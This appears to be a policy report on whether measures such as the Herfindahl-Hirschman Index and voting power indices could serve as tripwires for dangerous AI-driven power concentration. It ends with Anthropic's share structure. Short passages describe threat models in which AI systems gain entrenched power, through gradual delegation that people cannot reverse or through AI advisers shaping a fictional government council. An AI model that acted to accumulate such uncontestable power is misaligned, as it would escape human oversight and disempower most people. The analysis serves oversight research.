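# Measuring Power Concentration as a Tripwire for AI Oversight

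## What is dangerous concentration of power, and what would a tripwire for it have to do?

Power becomes concentrated when the ability to decide outcomes passes to a few actors. Political scientists study this in dictatorships, and economists study it in monopolies. More recently, a small number of researchers have begun to study it in artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that AI could let a few people, companies or governments, or AI systems themselves, gain power that nobody else can check. One response is to choose a number that rises as power concentrates, and to agree in advance on a threshold and on what happens when the number reaches it. People who work on AI safety call this a tripwire. Whether anyone can build one for power depends on what power is and what a tripwire needs to work.

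### Power and its extreme concentration

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) draws on Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against the resistance of others. Power in this sense is hard to measure because it is a capacity, which an actor can have without using. It is also relative, so the same army or data centre gives an actor more power where resistance is weak. Nobody can observe power directly, so any measure has to use an indicator, something observable that stands in for it.

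The world already has plenty of concentrated power. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, though no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Stead and Hobbs define a much more extreme concentration, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be power over what people know and believe.

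The definition has three parts, and a case must meet all of them.

- **Acquisition.** AI has to give the actor its power, through better models, more hardware, or a better position from which to exploit either.
- **Disempowerment.** The actor has to use that power against a majority. It might capture a government, take most of the income that now goes to labour, or control the information people rely on.
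- **Entrenchment.** The usual ways back have to close. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who could refuse an order, and company leaders have needed boards and senior staff. Loyal AI systems could make those people unnecessary.

Hadshar describes an invented scenario in which a developer gains this kind of power. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the US government then puts all American AI development under one secret council. Apex takes three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2035 the council's decisions shape world markets, and executives at Apex and one other firm direct the council.

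A state could concentrate power dangerously by gradually adding automated surveillance and enforcement to its existing security apparatus, until the ruler no longer depends on anyone's cooperation. An AI-enabled coup could do the same abruptly.

An AI model may gain power without seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe institutions that hand over consequential decisions one after another until people can no longer realistically take them back. They note that delegation alone does not amount to this while people can still replace the system or revise the arrangement. Stead and Hobbs write about actors whom AI empowers, so their wording does not quite cover a model that ends up holding the power itself, but the same three parts apply.

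### Resources, decisions and contestability

A measure of power can capture what an actor holds, which decisions it controls, or whether others can still contest the result. Figures on what an actor holds are the easiest to find. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't measure what the companies can make anyone else do.

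The Apex story shows how widely the three can diverge. In 2032 Apex wants to merge with a rival, which would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems under one company. A measure of resources would detect this immediately. A count of council votes would show Apex with a third, which looks modest. When the president proposes to block the merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex's power comes mainly from its influence over the advice everyone else receives, which neither number measures. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it does suggest that contestability, which matters most to the definition, will be the hardest of the three to quantify.

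### When concentration might be a good thing

A frontier model costs a great deal to train but comparatively little to copy, so a few large developers can serve the world more cheaply than hundreds of small ones. There is also a safety case for fewer developers, which Hadshar sets out before answering it. A sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on precautions. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. Catastrophic misuse, of bioweapons for example, would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company's framework for catastrophic risk, rests on a related worry that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

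The record of unchecked rulers counts against this. Hadshar cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. She thinks people willing to seize power quite likely have other bad traits too. Even kind rulers would carry a narrow set of values into the future, and in an automated economy the rest of humanity would have no labour to withhold. Some developers also argue for dispersing power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasted "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" with people holding power in a decentralised way; TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes the sentence. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial stake in the outcome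 of this argument, so their reasons should carry more weight than their endorsements.

The safety case for concentration looks weakest during the transition to a single developer. A world with one developer might race less, but Hadshar replies that the competition to become that developer would raise the stakes for everybody. She also points to other ways of managing the same risks, such as regulation, international coordination and technical progress. She still considers it unclear whether concentration would, on balance, make the other dangers of AI better or worse. A high share of something is therefore not yet a harm, and a tripwire that reacts to size alone would also go off for efficient firms and careful ones.

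### Tripwires and if-then commitments

The current idea of a tripwire owes a lot to Holden Karnofsky, who worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains what he calls if-then commitments. Each one names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that any model with that capability needs, and the developer holds back its work until those safeguards are ready. The capability is the tripwire in these commitments, but a tripwire can be any measurable condition that triggers an action when it is met, as long as both the condition and the action are fixed in advance. The threshold is the value at which the tripwire fires.

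Karnofsky works through one example in detail. The "if" is a model whose coaching would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. He pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

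Testers can't give novices the model and see whether they build the weapon, so they use laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, or question-and-answer tests. A poor score on an easy test shows that a model is far from having the dangerous capability, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has it. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the "then" part of an if-then commitment takes effect once tests suggest that the capability is near.

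In a second paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. It connects to a plausible account of how harm would come about.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult measures, since cheap ones need no elaborate commitment.
3. The potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion.
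4. Its description can guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

None of the six candidates he then proposed is directly about concentrated power. The closest is the ability to automate AI research, which is how Apex began.

Extreme concentration of power has a plausible threat model, hard remedies and enormous potential damage, and the people who worry about it think it could come soon. But a limit eval for it is hard to design, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps with a dangerous task but can't stage a takeover of a society to see whether anyone manages to resist. In his primer, Karnofsky also thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for risks that build up over many smaller incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.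 Power often grows this way, one merger, contract or data centre at a time. There are also sudden routes, which Stead and Hobbs say include the hacking or seizure of AI systems, but those would leave very little time to respond.

### What became of the approach

Anthropic published the first company framework of if-then commitments in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and they trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to these frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

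Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, led the rewrite and gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). In May 2025 the company had switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because declaring the next thresholds crossed would have required a pause or slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Still, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had placed its model Claude Opus 4.6 below a threshold for automated AI research while conceding that such judgements were getting harder and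 "more subjective than we would like".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for going back on its word. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still expect the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes to tie a severe penalty to a measurement, at least when the actor who would face the penalty also does the measuring.

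Anthropic's current policy still has thresholds, and one of them comes close to a tripwire for power. It covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff for no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry then have controls strong enough to restrain even their own chief executives, but it does not promise to follow this recommendation unless others do too.

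OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

### Five tests for a measure of power

This history and the definition of power yield five tests for any candidate measure. A measure should track power, be visible to outsiders, change early enough, be hard to game, and point to a definite action.

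Measures that track a danger closely tend to be harder to observe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold for dangerous models. The computing power used in training is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. The EU AI Act still uses it, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. Capabilities are a better proxy but harder to assess. Estimates of the risk itself would be ideal, but they are highly unreliable in practice. Measures of power probably follow the same pattern, with chip counts among the easiest to observe and contestability among the hardest. The paper proposes using computing power as a first filter to pick out cases for closer scrutiny, and crude measures of power seem suited to the same role.

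Outside assessors may be unable to share everything they see, even when a company invites them in. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had a high degree of access to the company. They could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A regulator with legal powers might do better, but rival states and the public would still have to rely on someone else's account of the evidence.

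A tripwire has to provide enough lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the point when an actor is too entrenched for intervention to work. A measure that rises only after that point can't serve as a warning, however accurate it is. Lowering the threshold gives more lead time but causes more false alarms.

Gaming a measure means changing the number without changing the power it is meant to track. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that pretraining loss could be gamed. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss would therefore push developers to put more effort into that stage, and their models could grow more capable without the loss changing. The objection holds even though Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and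 was answering a competitor's proposal. Measures of power can be gamed in the same way. For example, a company under a cap on the chips it owns could rent them.

Finally, a tripwire has to establish what happens when it is crossed. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2024, defined critical capability levels without specifying which safeguards went with which level, so crossing one would have led only to a discussion. A tripwire for power is further complicated because the response also shifts power. Hadshar warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The planned response therefore has to specify who acts, what they may do, and who can stop them.

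## What do market concentration indices show about AI?

Competition authorities already use something close to a tripwire for economic power. When two companies propose to merge, American officials calculate how concentrated the market would become, and above a published threshold they presume that the merger would harm competition. Their measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is calculated from market shares alone. That makes it a natural first candidate for AI, provided that the market can be defined.

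### How the index works

To calculate the HHI, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 100², or 10,000, when one firm has the whole market, and 10 when a thousand firms have 0.1% each. Squaring the market shares gives large firms more weight than their share alone would, so a firm with 40% adds sixteen times as much to the index as a firm with 10%.

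Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the new firm has 30% and the HHI rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares (here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400), because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the example, the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.9.

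A simpler measure, the concentration ratio, adds up the shares of the top few firms. In the example, the top three have 90% before the merger and 100% after it, but the top two have 70% both times, so a two-firm ratio would not show the merger. The HHI rises with every merger, but it can obscure how large the biggest firm is. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a market where one firm has half the sales and thousands of tiny firms share the rest scores almost exactly the same. Anyone worried about power would find the second market much more alarming, so it makes sense to report the largest share alongside the index.

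### Thresholds in merger control

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published their current Merger Guidelines in December 2023. Under these guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger would substantially lessen competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. Companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence. The merger in the example easily exceeds both HHI thresholds.

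These guidelines remained in effect after the administration that wrote them left office, as the FTC's new chairman confirmed in a memo to his staff, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025). Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping reviews in July 2026. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported that the FTC also applies them to AI deals.

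The European Union uses the HHI the other way round, to pick out mergers that probably don't need a close look. On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new guidelines, which will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The draft from April had four "safe harbours", which Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists. A merger was unlikely to raise concerns if it met any one of these conditions:

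- The combined market share is below 25%.
- The combined share is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250.

The American thresholds and the European draft can lead to opposite conclusions about the same deal. If a firm with 40% of a concentrated market buys a rival with 1.5%, the HHI rises by 120, which is enough to trigger the American presumption but small enough for a European safe harbour. The American threshold has also changed over time. Under the 2010 guidelines, a market counted as highly concentrated only above 2,500, so a market at 2,000 entered that category in 2023 without any change in market shares. There is no natural level at which concentration becomes dangerous, so a threshold for AI would also be a judgement.

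In practice, regulators use a concentration index to decide whether to open an inquiry, but it rarely determines the outcome. The European Commission called its thresholds indicative and approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026).

Merger thresholds also have two large gaps. First, a firm with 40% of a market can buy any rival with less than 1.25% without raising the HHI by 100 points, and most AI start-ups are far smaller than that. Second, the thresholds apply only to mergers. If a developer went from 20% to 80% of a market by building better models, its own contribution to the HHI would rise from 400 to 6,400, but the merger guidelines would not apply. The law on monopolisation might. The fictional Apex AI gained its lead this way, by automating its research,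 long before it proposed a merger.

### Concentration along the AI supply chain

The most systematic attempt to apply the HHI to AI is by Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) scored each layer of the supply chain as of July 2026. The effective numbers of firms below are calculated from those scores.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
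|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Market concentration rises steeply from the AI models that people use to the equipment behind them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Concentration is also high among raw materials, with China producing about 99% of the world's gallium.

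Akimitsu labels each figure by how directly it measures its target. A "measured" value comes from a primary count or official statistics, a "derived" value is calculated from measured ones, a "modeled" value is a documented estimate with stated assumptions, and a "proxy" is a substitute with a known gap. The cloud score is a proxy because it uses Synergy Research Group's revenue figures in place of installed computing capacity. It therefore omits any company that builds data centres for its own models and sells no cloud services. The memory and packaging scores rest on two other commercial trackers, Counterpoint Research and TrendForce, whose market-share figures change from quarter to quarter. Where a source groups small firms together, Akimitsu leaves their combined share unsquared, so the true HHI is at least as high as the reported one.

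The score for models rests on the weakest data. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one interface. On 20 July 2026, about a dozen suppliers shared its traffic. The investor Tunguz calls OpenRouter "not the whole AI economy" and describes its users as developers who can switch models quickly and compare prices every day. They probably spread their business across more suppliers than most users do. OpenRouter's data also exclude conversations in ChatGPT's app, contracts that large companies sign directly with a model's maker, and models that people run on their own machines. If one company's models accounted for half of all use, that share alone would add 2,500 points and put the market well above the American threshold.

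This matters for Akimitsu's main conclusion that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. There is strong evidence that chip production is highly concentrated, but the evidence that the market for models isn't concentrated depends on one unusual group of customers.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Merger regulators usually worry that a dominant firm will raise its prices. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price affects the price of the final product only in proportion to the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1%. The danger is losing the supply, because the chip can't be made without the input. A high HHI in these layers therefore indicates that somebody may be able to stop production, but it doesn't identify who. ASML has a score of 10,000, yet it needs licences from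 the Dutch government to export its most advanced machines and has never been able to sell them to China, so governments hold much of the power that comes with its monopoly.

A tripwire set at 1,800 would work badly across this chain. It would already have fired for memory, packaging and lithography, and for lithography it would have fired as soon as the machines went on sale. But it would not fire for AI developers, who are the main subject of fears about concentrated power.

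### Counting by firm and by country

The same AI market can look competitive or highly concentrated depending on who counts as one actor. If twenty developers each hold 5% of a market, the HHI is 20 × 5² = 500. If ten of them are American, ten are Chinese, and each country counts as one actor, the HHI becomes 2 × 50² = 5,000, even though no developer's share has changed.

Akimitsu finds much higher concentration by country than by developer in Epoch AI's counts of frontier models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index by developer was about 490 in 2025, while the index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July, and Akimitsu treats it as provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, giving an index of about 4,000. Counting releases gives a minor model the same weight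 as a flagship, but usage is also highly concentrated by country. Chinese models had about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026 and American ones 33%, which implies an index of around 5,400. The exact level of concentration by country is uncertain, but China and the United States clearly dominate.

Whether to measure concentration by firm or by country depends on whether the firms in a country can act as one. Measuring by firm makes more sense when they compete for customers, while measuring by country is more accurate when a government can tell them all what to do. In Hadshar's scenario, the American government puts all of the country's AI development under one council. That decision would make the country measure more accurate for the United States, but an HHI calculated by firm would not immediately change. A similar question arises when the same investors own large stakes in several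 competitors.

### Market share and market power

Even perfect data on market shares wouldn't show whether concentration gives a company power over its market. The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 2019, as Akimitsu recounts, that concentration alone isn't a reliable measure of market power. A company that halves its costs may cut its prices, win customers and raise the HHI, all because competition is working. Shapiro thinks that the reason for the increase matters, and that economists can judge it only market by market. Steven Berry and his co-authors warned in the same year against returning to the "structure-conduct-performance" approach, which inferred market power directly from concentration and which economists had long discredited.

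Whether concentration appears to rise or fall can depend on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites a study by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Akimitsu replies that the layers of the AI supply chain avoid this problem because each is a step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. This is convincing for extreme-ultraviolet lithography but less so for packaging, where the 90% figure is TSMC's share of CoWoS, the company's own name for its packaging technology. Intel and others offer alternatives, and a wider market that included them would have a lower concentration score.

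In *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (*Network Law Review*, November 2026), Hovenkamp argues that market shares are especially unreliable in digital markets. Many products are free, switching is easy, and people often use several services at once, so shares can shift abruptly. Hovenkamp's examples from AI are the rapid growth of Grok and DeepSeek. Economists prefer to measure the gap between a firm's price and its cost of serving one more customer, but for digital products that cost is close to zero, and there is no workable way to include the cost of development. Hovenkamp therefore wants authorities to require higher shares than usual, check that they last, and look for other evidence that links them to power.

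Grok and DeepSeek show that leading positions in AI are vulnerable. But Elon Musk financed the first and a Chinese hedge fund the second, so they are better evidence that very rich challengers can enter the market than that anyone can. Requiring market shares to last fits the definition of extreme concentration well, since a lead that disappears in a year hasn't become entrenched. It also delays the alarm, because we have to wait to find out whether a position lasts. That delay does little harm to Hovenkamp's aim of stopping courts from punishing healthy competition, but it could use up most of the time a tripwire is supposed to leave for a response.

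A more basic difficulty is that nobody agrees on what to count. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines revenue, tokens processed (the fragments of text that models read and write), downloads and web traffic. None of these covers the whole market, and they can't simply be added together. A company can download an open-weight model once, free of charge, and then run it for millions of customers, so revenue would understate the developer's position. The developer of a closed model earns money from every request but has no downloads, so a count of downloads would leave it out altogether.

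Authorities normally define the market, then measure shares, then decide whether any firm has market power. Thomas argues that where the data are this poor, the three steps merge into a single analysis of how competition actually works. That may well be the right approach for a court, but it removes the HHI's appeal as a tripwire, which is that people can set a threshold in advance and later agree on whether the market has reached it.

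Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard to supplement the traditional measures. Aoki, who works at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, would track six things:

- market power
- entry and scaling
- innovation
- market mobility, or how much firms change places
- switching by customers
- access to strategic inputs

Several of these bear on whether others can still challenge the leader, which the HHI doesn't measure. A company with 60% of a market is less worrying if new firms keep arriving and can buy the chips they need. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the European draft similarly accepted that a firm with no market share can be an important competitor, and it proposed looking at research spending, patents and access to data.

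The drawback is that Aoki's weights differ between technologies and change over time. If officials can adjust the weights after seeing the data, companies will lobby them to do so, and the dashboard can't trigger an action agreed on beforehand. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate condition for one or two of the dials, such as a share above 50% for two years during which no new developer gained 5%. This rule would be cruder than the full dashboard, but outsiders could check it.

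### How companies can keep the number down

The easiest way to lower an HHI is to argue for a wider market. If a company has 60% of a market and persuades a court that the real market is three times as large, its share falls to 20% and its contribution to the index falls from 3,600 to 400. The FTC's case against Meta depended largely on how the market was defined. The agency described a market for keeping up with friends and family that excluded TikTok and YouTube. The judge found it more realistic to include them, and in November 2025 he ruled that the FTC had failed to prove a monopoly. Arguments for a wider market can be legitimate, as the judge found here, but AI companies will have many ways to make them because a chatbot competes with search engines, office software and human professionals.

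A company can also get a rival's staff and technology without buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, largely to license its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion, as did Nvidia with the chip designer Groq at the end of 2025 for a reported $20 billion. According to Chambers, American companies have to notify the authorities when they acquire voting shares, assets or stakes in unincorporated businesses. Hiring people doesn't fall into any of these categories, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as buying an asset.

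The companies may have had other reasons for these deals, such as speed, so their structure doesn't prove that they meant to avoid review. The structure also doesn't always prevent review. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance, then cleared it because Inflection was such a small competitor. The HHI would not have helped either way, because Inflection continued as a company with a tiny market share while the people who might have made it a serious rival went to work for Microsoft.

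Finally, companies can keep deals small enough that they don't have to report them. The American notification threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, and Chambers notes that it includes no test of market share. A dominant developer could therefore buy a series of competitors, each for less than that, and officials might never calculate an HHI for any of the purchases.

The best evidence that companies respond to merger-notification thresholds comes from the economist Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). In 2001 the United States abruptly raised its threshold to $50 million, and notifications fell by about 70%. Wollmann compared deals that no longer required notification with larger ones that still did, before and after the change. He also separated mergers between competitors from other mergers, which antitrust officials were unlikely to challenge. Among the newly exempt deals,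 investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply, with no comparable rise among the larger deals. A general boom in mergers can't easily explain this pattern, since it would have affected both sizes of deal and both kinds of merger. The study doesn't measure whether the additional mergers raised prices.

American agencies can still challenge an unreported merger at any time. They have less information than they did a year ago, because a Texas court struck down a more demanding notification form in February 2026. They can also be very slow. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost at a trial that began in 2025 and appealed in January 2026, almost fourteen years after Facebook bought Instagram.

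## What do voting power indices add?

The HHI is based on the size of each actor's holding, which can be a poor guide to who gets their way when actors decide by voting. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The shareholders with 49 votes and 1 vote both need the support of the one with 50 to pass a motion, and that support is enough for either of them. The two are therefore equally powerful, although one has 49 times as many votes as the other.

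Now suppose the largest shareholder buys the single vote. An HHI calculated from votes rises by 100, from 4,902 to 5,002, but the American presumption against mergers requires an increase of more than 100. Yet the buyer, who used to need an ally for every decision, can now decide alone. Voting power indices can detect this kind of change. They might be useful for AI because shareholders, directors and trustees choose the people who run AI companies, and the rules they vote under are sometimes public.

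### Two ways of counting swings

A weighted voting game consists of a list of voters, the number of votes each one has, and a quota, the number of votes a motion needs to pass. The voters who support a motion form a coalition, which wins if its votes reach the quota. A swing occurs when a voter joins a losing coalition and makes it a winning one. Power indices count swings, and the two best-known indices count them differently.

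Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. It is based on voters joining a coalition one at a time. In any ordering, exactly one voter brings the total up to the quota, and a voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all orderings in which that voter does so. The three shareholders, A (50 votes), B (49) and C (1), can join in six orders. B completes the majority only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. A completes it in the other four. The index is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

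In general, the index for voter i adds up one term for every losing coalition S that i would turn into a winning one:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of voters and |S| is the number of voters in S. Each term is the fraction of orderings in which the members of S come first, then voter i, then everybody else. For A, the coalitions {B} and {C} contribute 1/6 each and {B, C} contributes 2/6, for a total of 2/3.

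The Banzhaf index ignores the order. The lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had proposed the same measure in 1946. It takes the number of swings a voter has, ηᵢ, and divides it by the number of coalitions the other voters could form:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

B and C can form four coalitions between them, counting the empty one. A has a swing in three of these, so A's index is 3/4. B and C have one swing each, so each has an index of 1/4. These figures don't add up to 1, so to get shares of power, analysts divide each voter's swings by the total number of swings. This normalised Banzhaf index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

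The Banzhaf index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, while the Shapley-Shubik index assumes that all orderings are (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025, *InfluenceNet*). Both assumptions also describe how people vote. Treating all coalitions as equally likely means assuming that every other voter tosses a fair coin, so their votes are independent. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the chance of a swing if each proposal has some general appeal, p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and everyone supports it with probability p. This allows votes to move together, because they all depend on the proposal's appeal.

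In the field's most famous result, Luxembourg had 6% of the votes but no voting power in the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community. France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had an even number of votes, so no combination of them could total 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never make the difference. Belgium, with 12% of the votes, had a normalised Banzhaf index of 14%.

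Luxembourg's voting power was zero only on proposals from the European Commission. On other matters decided by qualified majority, the treaty also required at least four countries to vote in favour, so Luxembourg could be the fourth when the three largest agreed. Its power depended on the kind of decision the Council was taking, as does that of shareholders in at least one large AI company.

### Who controls Anthropic

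Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the voting rights of each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees get Class E shares, which let them vote on only a few matters, and business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.

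The founders' company can meet the quota for an ordinary resolution alone. Adding its votes to any coalition of the others turns that coalition from losing to winning, so both indices give the company 1 and everyone else 0. When the trust elects its directors, the trust has 1 and the founders have 0.

| Decision | Founders' company | Trust | Class A shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shareholder resolutions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
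| Electing most of the board | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Electing the other directors | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two kinds of control together because they aren't percentages of the same vote. Averaging the rows of the table would be no better unless we knew how much each kind of decision matters.

Public investors had bought 1,127 million Class A shares at $83 each when the offering closed on 20 November, according to Anthropic (2026). They paid about $93.5 billion for shares with a voting power index of 0. The company had warned that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

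The founders also have to agree among themselves. If each of the seven has one vote and a majority decides, each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/7, and no founder controls the company alone. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of them agrees, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. When all seven vote yes or no, one side always has a majority. If one founder left, the other six could split three to three, and the Class A shareholders would then decide. Under the Banzhaf assumption that would happen 31% of the time, so the departure would raise the index of the Class A shareholders as a group from 0 to 0.31. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

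The trust's position may be less secure than its index suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If overruling it requires both groups' consent, each group has an index of 1/2 on that question and the trust has an index of 0.

Small rules inside a board can also matter a great deal. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that before the offering, Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. With all seven seats filled, each director would have had 1/7 of the voting power, or 14%. With six directors and a tie-breaking vote, the chief executive had 1/3 on both indices, and each of the others had 13%. Nobody had gained a seat or a share, but a power index can still quantify this sort of shift,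 unlike a list of directors.

### Control at other developers

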